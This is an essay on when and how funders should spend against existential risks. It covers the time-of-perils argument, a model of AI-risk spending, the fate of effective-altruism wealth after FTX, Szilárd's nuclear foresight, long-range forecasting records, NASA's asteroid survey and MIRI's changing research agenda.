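The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on the starting level of risk. Halving a 20% risk gains half a century's worth of value, and so does halving a 2% risk. A higher risk makes a catastrophe this century more likely, but it also makes it more likely that a later one will destroy whatever people protect today. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value.

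Work against existential risk can be worth far more if the risk later falls to a low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, counting this one, and let *V* be the value of the future once it is over. The gain from removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk becomes

*fv*(1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*) + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *fV*.

The second term accounts for nearly all the value when *N* is small and the later risk is very low. The table shows the gain, in centuries, from cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

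| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far. Future technologies may be more destructive than present ones, and he objects that the idea of humanity soon becoming wise enough to manage them is too vague. He also criticises an economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety. In that model consumption creates the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. For a funder who works on AI, the paper has a serious gap, because it doesn't address the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period. Thorstad considers that subject too large for the paper.

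If the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, removing a tenth of the risk in either of those centuries is worth 16 centuries, viewed from today. Removing a tenth of the third century's risk is worth only about 0.06 centuries. In this model, a funder therefore loses nothing by saving for part of the dangerous period, but loses almost all the value by saving past its end. A patient funder who believes in the time of perils has to spend before it ends, although she doesn't know when that will be.

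### A calculation that favours faster spending

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built such a deadline into a model of spending on AI risk in 2022. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for it. Each year she can save, spend on research, or spend on influence over the people who build AI. Research and influence are stocks, which grow with spending and shrink as they go out of date. With their best guesses for the main inputs, the yearly changes are

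change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = *c* × (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence.

The small exponents mean strongly diminishing returns. Doubling the money for research produces only 23% more new research that year. Influence fades much faster than research, with half gone in less than three years. The factor *c* falls over time because more groups compete for influence. Cook and Corlouer thought a dollar might eventually buy a fiftieth as much influence as it did in 2015.

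In the model, research and influence together determine the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, more achieves a lot, and preparation beyond a certain point adds little. The model weights each possible AGI arrival date by its probability and uses optimal control, a mathematical method for choosing a whole path of decisions at once, to find the spending plan with the best overall chance of success.

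Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. Under their model, funders should spend between 5% and 35% a year on average up to 2030.

| Median date for artificial general intelligence | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% | About 30% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 12% | 6% to 8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 10% | 5% to 9% |

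Because the curve is S-shaped, the difficulty of safety can lead a funder to spend either sooner or later. If safety is hard and AI is decades away, she saves until she can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AI is close, she has no time to save and must spend what she has.

The best plan usually gave a chance of success 5% to 15% higher, in relative terms, than a policy of spending only the investment returns. For example, it might raise a 40% chance to between 42% and 46%. This gain is modest compared with the differences in spending, which suggests that funders can miss the ideal spending rate by a fair amount without losing much. When Cook and Corlouer allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best constant spending rate was only 4% to 6% a year.

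A late warning made a larger difference. If funders learned six months ahead that artificial general intelligence was coming, and could spend a tenth of their money in that time, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it rose by 56%. The prospect of a warning also raised the best rate of early spending, though one might expect it to favour saving. Cook and Corlouer suspected that last-minute money makes it possible to reach the steep part of the curve, which makes earlier work more valuable too.

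They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it covers only research the funder pays for, although universities and companies might solve part of the problem without her. The model also assumes that spending can't speed up or delay the arrival of AI, and that safety research and AI progress don't affect each other. It has around 40 inputs, many of them guesses, and the computer doesn't always find the best plan.

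Cook and Corlouer's model also has only one funder, whereas Trammell's patient funder saves because someone else is spending too fast. Their result is therefore advice for all AI funders taken together. A small donor who thinks the others are already spending too quickly could accept that result and still save.

### What happened to the money

Their 2022 inputs are now mainly of historical interest. They counted $32.3 billion of wealth connected with effective altruism, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They assumed that at least $4 billion of the total was meant for AI risk and would at first grow by 20% a year. FTX collapsed the following month, and more than half of the $32.3 billion vanished. Applying their 15% share for AI to the remainder gives about $2.3 billion.

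Spending on AI has probably risen above their 3% since then. If all of the $150 million that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025 had gone to AI, it would have been 6.5% of $2.3 billion. Most of the organisation's AI grantmakers work outside that team, so its total for AI was probably higher. But investments have changed in value since 2022, and $150 million would be less than 3% of any fund larger than $5 billion. Calculating a precise rate for 2025 or 2026 would require knowing how much of their present wealth the main donors intend to spend on AI.

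### Losing the fund, its purpose or the opportunity

The FTX collapse is an extreme example of a risk that every saver faces. In the table, $1,000 earns 5% a year for 100 years, with a constant yearly chance of losing everything.

| Yearly chance of total loss | Expected value after 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | $131,500 |
| 1% | $48,100 |
| 3% | $6,300 |
| 5% | $780 |

Governments are one possible cause of loss. In 1961 American authorities fought trusts that planned to collect interest for 500 years, partly because they feared such trusts would one day own everything. Payout rules are a milder limit. If a foundation earns 7% a year and gives away 5% of its assets each year, its fund will be about five times as large after a century, compared with 868 times if it gave nothing away. In 2021 two US senators introduced a bill that would have extended payout rules to donor-advised funds, accounts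 in which people set money aside for later gifts.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, cites Thorstad's observation that most Western democracies already prohibit patient philanthropy. She thinks that even England would almost certainly ban it if foundations began to accumulate enormous wealth. She also thinks it should be banned, because such foundations could threaten democracy. If she is right, a patient fund is safest while it is small, which limits the good that compounding can do.

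Many endowments have failed, but it is hard to calculate a failure rate from these examples. In *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, an exchange between Trammell and a critic, Trammell argues that some founders may never have intended their charities to last. Calculating the rate also requires knowing how many similar funds survived.

A fund can survive but stop serving its purpose if future trustees have different values or follow instructions that no longer make sense. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* suggests subtracting the yearly chance of this from the fund's return, as one would for theft or bankruptcy. Giving trustees more freedom protects against outdated instructions but makes it easier for them to abandon the founder's aims.

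Lost opportunities are harder to reduce to a yearly percentage. Bouchard imagines spending $10 billion now to save at least 1.8 million lives. Invested at 7% for a century, the same money would grow to $8.68 trillion. If poor countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, she estimates that saving a life will cost $7.5 million, so the larger fund would save only about 1.16 million people. The result depends heavily on that cost, and if it were below about $4.8 million per life, waiting would save more people.

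Her other argument is that poor people could invest the money themselves if they wanted it to grow. Trammell replied in the comments that people tend to care too little about their own later lives and about their descendants, so a donor who cares equally about everyone should be more patient than the recipients. He added that his argument requires only that some later time will be better than the present, not necessarily exactly 100 years from now, and that it allows for a substantial yearly risk of expropriation.

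That reply works less well for a catastrophe that could kill everyone, because the fund's later beneficiaries may never exist. A better reason to save in this case is to have a reserve for emergencies. Bouchard thinks governments, active foundations and individual donors can provide one without a special fund. Jason, a commenter on her essay, doubted that large foundations would move fast enough. Any reserve is useful only if its owner can spend it in time. In Cook and Corlouer's scenario with six months' warning, funders could spend only a tenth of their money, so a reserve of $100 million would have paid for $10 million of work.

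## Whether dangers can be foreseen well enough to prepare

The owner of a reserve has to recognise the danger in time to spend the reserve on it, and early research helps only if it fits the danger that arrives. Each of the four answers therefore assumes something about how much people can foresee. The evidence comes from histories of people who acted early on a prediction and from forecasts that researchers later scored for accuracy.

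### The search for earlier cases

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* looks for past efforts that share six features:

- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
- Leading scientists are not very worried about it.
- Predicting it takes a complicated argument.
- The remedy is of little use for anything else.
- People get one attempt, with little feedback along the way.
- They begin at least fifteen years before they expect the danger.

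Critics had suggested that work on AI safety has all six features and that very few successful efforts share all six. This is bad news for AI safety if people have often made such efforts and failed, but it is much weaker evidence if they have rarely tried.

The search produced four candidates, all about nuclear weapons. Three were efforts by the physicist Leó Szilárd. The fourth was H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic bombs that burn indefinitely. AI Impacts wasn't sure that Wells meant it as a warning, and a novel isn't really a specific remedy. The list therefore contains little more than one case, Szilárd's.

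AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) added 20 more leads. One researcher spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 0 to 10 on these features and on the severity of the danger. More than two-thirds of the total score depended on how early people acted and how little feedback they had. No lead scored higher than Szilárd's 7.24, and the average was 5.6.

The second-highest score, 7.11, went to Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria. AI Impacts dates the first documented resistance to more than twenty years later. But doctors were already finding penicillin-resistant staphylococci in the 1940s, so Fleming's warning came much less far in advance than its score suggests.

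Few cases fit, partly because it is very hard to meet all six conditions at once. If a third of all efforts met each condition, and the conditions were unrelated, only one effort in 729 would meet all six. Some efforts also had unexpected sources of feedback. The Swiss, for example, could plan their mountain defences by watching other countries fight.

AI Impacts' researcher looked online, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a bounty for leads, which will mostly turn up famous cases. A remedy that prevented a danger entirely might leave little trace, and so might a failure that nobody wrote about. The scores are also very uncertain. For more than half of the cases, the researcher's high estimate was above his best guess for Szilárd. Clear examples are hard to find, but we can't infer from this that such efforts usually fail, because AI Impacts had not yet compared the results of those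 efforts.

AI Impacts suggests that people preparing for advanced AI may get more feedback than they expect, as others did, or that AI may really be unusual. The experiments on automated safety research support the first possibility for failures that people can already measure in working systems, but they provide little evidence about failures that would appear only in far more capable ones.

### A patent for a reaction nobody had found

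Katja Grace investigated Szilárd's efforts in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had independently checked them.

Szilárd thought that some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. Each reaction could then set off two more, so the energy released would grow very quickly. He applied for a British patent in 1934. The War Office declined to keep it secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, after he warned that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

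Grace couldn't tell whether Szilárd wanted the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but concluded that it did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that he favoured the second explanation. A secret military patent would oblige security and technical staff to examine the idea, and Szilárd hoped they would pay for research, but they didn't. The patent stayed secret until 1949, though it contained little that a bomb-maker could have used.

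Wellerstein explains on his blog, Restricted Data, that Szilárd knew of no element that behaved as he needed. In Szilárd's main example, each reaction set off only one more, so the chain could never grow into an explosion. It also relied on pairs of neutrons bound together, which no experiment had found. Wellerstein thinks scientists in 1934 were right to dismiss it. A reader objected that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had suggested such particles in 1920. Wellerstein accepted that they were a respectable speculation, but thought it odd to patent a machine that depended on them.

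Money might not have helped Szilárd much. He planned to fire neutrons at one material after another, starting far from uranium. Enrico Fermi had meanwhile been firing neutrons at uranium and splitting its atoms without realising it. Szilárd was right that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but he had the wrong reaction in mind and was looking for it in the wrong materials. This is a good example of what Ord calls nearsightedness.

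### The campaign for secrecy

Szilárd learned in New York in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. This was the kind of reaction he had been looking for, provided that each split released enough neutrons. He wanted physicists to keep any evidence that it did from Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

Fermi, by then at Columbia University, answered the proposal with "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and that the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilárd thought it was to assume that the reaction would work. On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments, and said he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that splitting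 uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing but agreed to hold back its papers. On 31 March Szilárd and his friends sent Paris a detailed plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and the editor of the main American physics journal was helping.

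Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. His group might also need credit for the discovery to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed to them much closer than a bomb. And an American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already announced the same result, so the secret seemed to be out.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, above the true figure of about 2.5. Their paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research began in both countries. The Soviet programme may have started in the same way.

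Secrecy worked better the next year. Szilárd withheld a paper on reactors, and the Columbia group withheld Fermi's measurement showing that reactors could use carbon. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon was unsuitable, and relied on a much rarer material that they never obtained enough of. In June 1940, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on the subject to a committee before printing them. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results, without a government order.

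According to MIRI, Grace thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build atomic bombs. Physics World repeats the popular account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs.

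Wellerstein disagrees and doubts that the bomb would have come any later without the letter, though he admits that this is speculative. The letter led to a small advisory committee that paid for experiments, and he thinks some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar one. By about 1941 American officials had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. British scientists then reported that the United States might be able to build one quite easily. The committee's chairman didn't pass the report on, so a British visitor took the case to Vannevar Bush, who ran much of American war research. Bush took over the work and expanded it. Grace also found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration.

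### Being right and changing the outcome

Szilárd was right about the most important thing, but his success depended on other people. In 1934 he had no experiment that would have convinced them. In 1939 he had one, but a single laboratory's refusal defeated the plan. In 1940 most physicists cooperated because a war had made the danger obvious. Hanson could fairly point out that Szilárd was most successful once everyone could see the problem.

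But Breit knew about the problem because Szilárd and his friend Eugene Wigner had discussed it with him at length. The failed campaign of 1939 had also got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. Wellerstein thinks the patent was valuable mainly because it kept Szilárd interested, so he understood what the discovery meant as soon as he heard of it. Szilárd's early work on the wrong reaction was useful mainly because it trained him, which is closer to Ord's argument than to Cotton-Barratt's.

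The war offers other examples of good foresight that had little effect. Szilárd, Bush and the physicist Niels Bohr all expected the bomb to start an arms race. Bush pressed for international control of nuclear weapons before any other country had them. In September 1945 he warned President Truman about a secret arms race, but the race happened anyway.

In late 1942, Bush forecast that the United States would start producing bombs around the beginning of 1945, at a cost of $400 million. The first was ready in July 1945, and the project cost $2 billion. He was close on the date but underestimated the cost by a factor of five, even though work was already under way and the expected date was less than three years off.

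These all come from a single history, that of the atomic bomb. Ord (2022) cautions that developing such a technology involves a good deal of chance and might go differently another time, so people should look to the bomb for hints rather than directions.

### Asilomar

The 1975 Asilomar conference is often cited as a success for early action. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the altered bacteria could spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US government based its 1976 rules for federally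 funded research on this approach.

Asilomar differed greatly from Szilárd's case. Biologists could already do the experiments, so an accident might have been months away rather than decades. Feedback was also quick, because laboratories could test the bacteria and adjust the precautions. Officials began to relax the rules within a few years, as evidence suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared. AI Impacts gave Asilomar a score of 5.70, about average for the cases in its survey.

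Its success is also disputed. Admirers say it let valuable research go ahead safely and kept the public's trust. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright argue that the organisers considered only laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and wider ethical questions, and that scientists wanted to regulate themselves before politicians did it for them. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request for a pause, later called the whole response an overreaction. If the experiments were never very dangerous, the lack of accidents is weak evidence that the precautions worked. The precautions could still have been sensible insurance, given what biologists knew in 1974.

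### Old forecasts are hard to score

Case histories can't show how often predictions come true, because people remember the striking ones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for a more systematic record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, to help Coefficient Giving judge how far it could rely on such forecasts. He reviewed earlier studies and commissioned a new one, but found it hard to learn much from any of them.

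Some old forecasts were precise enough to check. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Others were too vague to check, such as a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which did not define "reliable".

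Even the precise forecasts rarely came with a probability, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% confident, but poorly calibrated if they were 90% confident. The studies also seldom compared forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the existing trend, so an expert could look impressive by answering easy questions. Muehlhauser found that nobody had checked the accuracy of even some of the best-known forecasting exercises, so the forecasters probably had little reason to be careful.

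### Forecasts over 25 years

A small study avoids several of these problems. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back this up with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the probability that borders would change over the same periods.

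The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the researchers could calculate that rate only afterwards. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due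 to chance. Errors also grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons when forecasts were for dates further ahead.

The study's counts of right and wrong forecasts also show how often each group raised the alarm. The table treats any probability above 50% as an alarm and omits forecasts of exactly 50%.

| Forecasters | Alarms that proved false | Real changes they gave more than 50% |
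|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 23% | 74% |
| Others, on nuclear weapons | 45% | 41% |
| Border specialists | 24% | 37% |
| Others, on borders | 27% | 34% |

The nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer real changes. But only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the 74% comes from many forecasts about three countries. On borders, even the specialists gave about two out of three real changes less than a 50% chance, so someone who prepared only for the changes the specialists thought likely would have missed those.

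On average, the forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, though the second error was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts. They spent about a minute per country and could choose only multiples of 10%, and they chose zero in 65% of cases. Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from such easy questions and such a calm period.

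A good forecasting record can be a poor guide to whom to trust about catastrophes, because after many years without one, the lowest forecast scores best even if it was too low. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No nuclear weapon was used in combat, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used in the first ten years, they would have scored worse.

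The average of many forecasts was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters, and the benefit of averaging was largest for forecasts 25 years ahead. A funder who has to rely on long-range forecasts should therefore ask a group instead of picking the most impressive expert.

### The existential risk tournament

A larger exercise covered much rarer events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 other people, mostly specialists in particular dangers. They debated in teams and tried to change one another's minds. Tetlock and four co-authors published the first results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

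Superforecasters and experts remained far apart on the risk of human extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were about 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and nobody would be left to score them if humans went extinct.

The institute could score shorter-term questions, and in 2025 it reported on 38 of them. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting clean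 hydrogen to be cheaper and more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air.

The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction, so the results don't show that those who worried more about AI were right. Someone can correctly predict that AI will improve quickly and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. The results are stronger evidence about dates, because a forecaster who is surprised by how fast AI progresses within three years probably also expects later milestones too late.

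### What each position needs to foresee

Building up people and institutions requires the least foresight. Ord's funder needs to know that some serious danger is likely, that her students will have time to finish their studies, and roughly which skills will matter, although people can retrain. Scientists warned of a pandemic for many years without knowing which pathogen would cause it or when, and their warnings were enough to justify training epidemiologists.

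Direct work depends much more on knowing what form the danger will take. It doesn't require knowing the date, since even a small chance that the danger will arrive early can be enough to favour it. But Szilárd's search in the 1930s shows how little a correct general warning may help in choosing experiments. The nuclear specialists did better because they were judging a known technology in named countries, whose weapons programmes they could study. Early direct work is most likely to succeed when the danger is similarly well defined, or when researchers can test their remedies on something that already exists, as they can with AI now.

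People who want to wait don't need to know when a danger will arrive or what form it will take, as long as it becomes apparent in time, as Hanson expects. They do have to predict how much warning they will get. Six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first bomb, and only about four between the British report and the bomb. That was long enough to organise secrecy, but Bush did not get international control. The tournament's errors on AI are a particular problem for this position, because someone who underestimates the pace of progress will overestimate how much warning is left.

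Saving money requires the most accurate forecast of when a danger will arrive. The saver can let others choose the remedy, but she has to spend before the danger arrives or the best opportunities disappear. She will seldom have more than a rough yearly probability to guide her, and people are bad at working out what even that implies over long periods. If the risk stays constant, a danger with a 10% chance of arriving in the next five years has a 41% chance of arriving within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant risk implies. A saver who makes the same mistake will think she has more time than her own estimate of the risk allows.

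## How effort is wasted without coherent priorities

Funders who forecast a danger well can still waste money by allocating it badly. Most work on catastrophic risk comes from many funders and researchers who make decisions separately, and nobody has to check whether those decisions make sense together. When people work on the wrong danger or repeat each other's work, it is often because they did not set priorities together.

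### What a bad split costs

Suppose the funder has $100 million to divide between two dangers, and each doubling of effort against the first does four times as much good as a doubling against the second. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. It applies Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule to both dangers. If she spends *x* million dollars on the first and *y* million on the second,

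value = 0.8 ln(*x*) + 0.2 ln(*y*).

The next dollar does equal good on either danger when 0.8/*x* = 0.2/*y*. With $100 million in total, that means $80 million for the first and $20 million for the second. The three obvious ways to divide the money then score

- best split: 0.8 ln(80) + 0.2 ln(20) = 4.105
- even split: 0.8 ln(50) + 0.2 ln(50) = 3.912
- reversed split: 0.8 ln(20) + 0.2 ln(80) = 3.273.

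The scores have no natural unit, but she can convert differences between them into money. If she cuts her budget to a fraction *k* and keeps the same split, the score changes by ln(*k*). The even split scores 0.193 less than the best split, and e^(−0.193) is about 0.82. Dividing $100 million evenly therefore does as much good as dividing $82 million in the best way, which is equivalent to wasting 18% of the budget. The reversed split scores 0.832 less than the best, which is equivalent to wasting 56%.

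| Share spent on the more important danger | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|
| 99% | 35% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | None |
| 70% | 3% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 56% |

Rough priorities capture most of the gain. If a funder knows which of two dangers matters more and gives it between 70% and 90% of the money, she loses the equivalent of less than 5% of her budget, so there is little point in arguing about the exact figure. Priorities matter more when there are more dangers. If one danger out of ten has a weight of 0.8 and the other nine share the remaining 0.2, an even split is equivalent to losing 74% of the budget. These losses count as waste only if she could have known the weights, at least roughly, when she chose.

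Her best split also depends on what other people spend. If others have already put $80 million into the first danger and nothing into the second, the combined $180 million should be split $144 million to $36 million, so she should give $64 million to the first and $36 million to the second. She can't work this out unless the others tell her their plans. AI safety is short of mentors partly because each fellowship chooses its own intake.

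### A target that anyone could check

NASA's first asteroid survey had an unusually clear goal for an effort against a global danger. In 1998, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 1 km across within ten years. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, and one that size could do catastrophic damage. By the middle of 2000, astronomers were about halfway to the target, according to a newsletter published by SpaceRef (2000).

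Finding the second half took about another decade, probably because the easiest objects to find were found first. ECN's *NASA catalogs thousands of asteroids near Earth* (December 2011) reported that the survey was complete, with 93% of roughly 1,000 large objects found. The survey was completed about three years late.

The search was also cheap. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) put American spending on it at about $4 million a year, or about $52 million over thirteen years. The total is rough because spending varied and the WISE space telescope, which also surveyed asteroids, had its own budget.

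Because astronomers could estimate how many large objects existed, they could tell when they had found nearly all of them and should look for something else. In 2003 a NASA team considered which smaller objects to search for, whether to include comets, what the search would cost and how long it would take. This course setting led to a decision in 2005, when Congress set a new target of finding 90% of the objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

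### Waiting for someone else to pay

Congress provided no money for the second target. The search continued for five years on less than $4 million a year (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). NASA's programme manager estimated that it needed $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years (*NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*). That is roughly $67 million a year, so the search was getting about 6% of what it needed.

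In January 2010, *More funding needed to meet asteroid detection mandate* (Clark, 2010) reported a National Research Council finding that the administration had not requested money for the mandated detection work and Congress had not appropriated it. Each could publicly support the goal while treating the next step as the other's job. The MacArthur Foundation similarly risked leaving a gap when it stopped funding nuclear security and hoped that other donors would step in.

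NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin.

| Date | Share of objects over 140 metres found |
|---|---|
| 2009 | About 15% |
| 2014 | 24% |
| January 2019 | 40% |
| April 2025 | About 45% |

The shares are only roughly comparable because astronomers keep revising their estimate of the total. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a total of around 25,000, which would leave almost 14,000 objects unfound. At the average pace since 2009, reaching 90% would take another 24 years.

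NASA hopes to speed up the search with NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat, including dark ones, and can search closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a shortage of funds forced NASA to replan the project, which raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028. The Space Review reports that the telescope could be ready by autumn 2027, and NASA (2026) was still building it in October 2026. It should take 10 to 12 years to meet the target, so NASA will probably do so between 2037 and 2040, about two decades late.

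A numerical target didn't guarantee funding, though it let inspectors measure how far NASA had fallen short. NASA also needed a plan. In May 2025 the planetary defence office still had only one full-time civil servant in charge, helped by one contractor, and the NASA Office of Inspector General criticised it for having no detailed long-range strategy.

### Attention after an event

In February 2013 an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. NASA's budget request for the following year doubled the money for finding asteroids to $40 million. Dreier points out that the White House had settled on that figure before the explosion, so the explosion did not cause the increase.

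Dreier thinks the money followed NASA's plans for astronauts. The first large increase was in the budget request for 2011, just after a review suggested sending people to an asteroid on the way to Mars. The request for 2014 included a plan to move a small asteroid near the Moon for astronauts to visit. NASA needed to find suitable asteroids for both. Congress then paid for DART, a test of whether a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course, before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier suspects this had a lot to do with the Maryland laboratory that ran DART and had no other planetary mission coming up.

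This money did some good. Astronomers found asteroids faster after 2010, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed an asteroid's orbit. But the amounts spent depended more on what astronauts and a laboratory needed than on how many dangerous objects were still undiscovered. In 2018, spending on DART rose from $16 million to $41 million, while spending on the search for asteroids fell from $44 million to $35 million.

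AI is a clearer case of attention following an event. MIRI had warned about advanced AI for about twenty years, and most of its arguments were old by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. MIRI says that politicians and the public became much more willing to discuss extinction after the release. At a Senate forum the next year, the majority leader opened by asking people for their probability of doom.

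Reacting to an event can be sensible if the event provides new evidence. The capabilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, surprised some of MIRI's staff. MIRI lost time because it was unprepared. It had aimed most of its earlier outreach at technical audiences, so it had to start building capacity for public outreach when the public was already listening. Attention can also fade before new funding produces results, which is a familiar problem in biodefence.

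### Work without an agreed goal

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies strategy for reducing existential risk, says in its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* that people who work on AI governance have no clear definition of success, which makes long-term planning difficult. The group wants them to state a "theory of victory," an account of what a safe outcome would be and how their work would lead to it.

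Two aims can conflict even when both are meant to improve safety. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, tentatively hoped that the leading AI developer would be years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures without being overtaken. MIRI now wants governments to agree to halt all progress towards AI smarter than humans. A policy that helped one company pull ahead might serve the first aim but damage the second. A funder who supported groups pursuing each aim could be paying them to undo each other's work.

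Still, a young field may not know enough to choose a good target, and a bad one can do harm. A training programme can meet its target for graduates without making anyone safer, and governments have met climate spending targets with measures that cut emissions very little. The asteroid target worked because astronomers knew what they were looking for and roughly how many there were, whereas nobody can say how much of the AI alignment problem has been solved.

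### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI has changed its agenda several times. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to reject this assumption entirely, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it moved to "agent foundations", a theoretical programme on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, including about itself.

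In 2017 MIRI began a more engineering-heavy programme to find a new way of building AI that would be easier to align and wouldn't depend on gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by adjusting it in small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly for the time left. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 on all its work, including this project.

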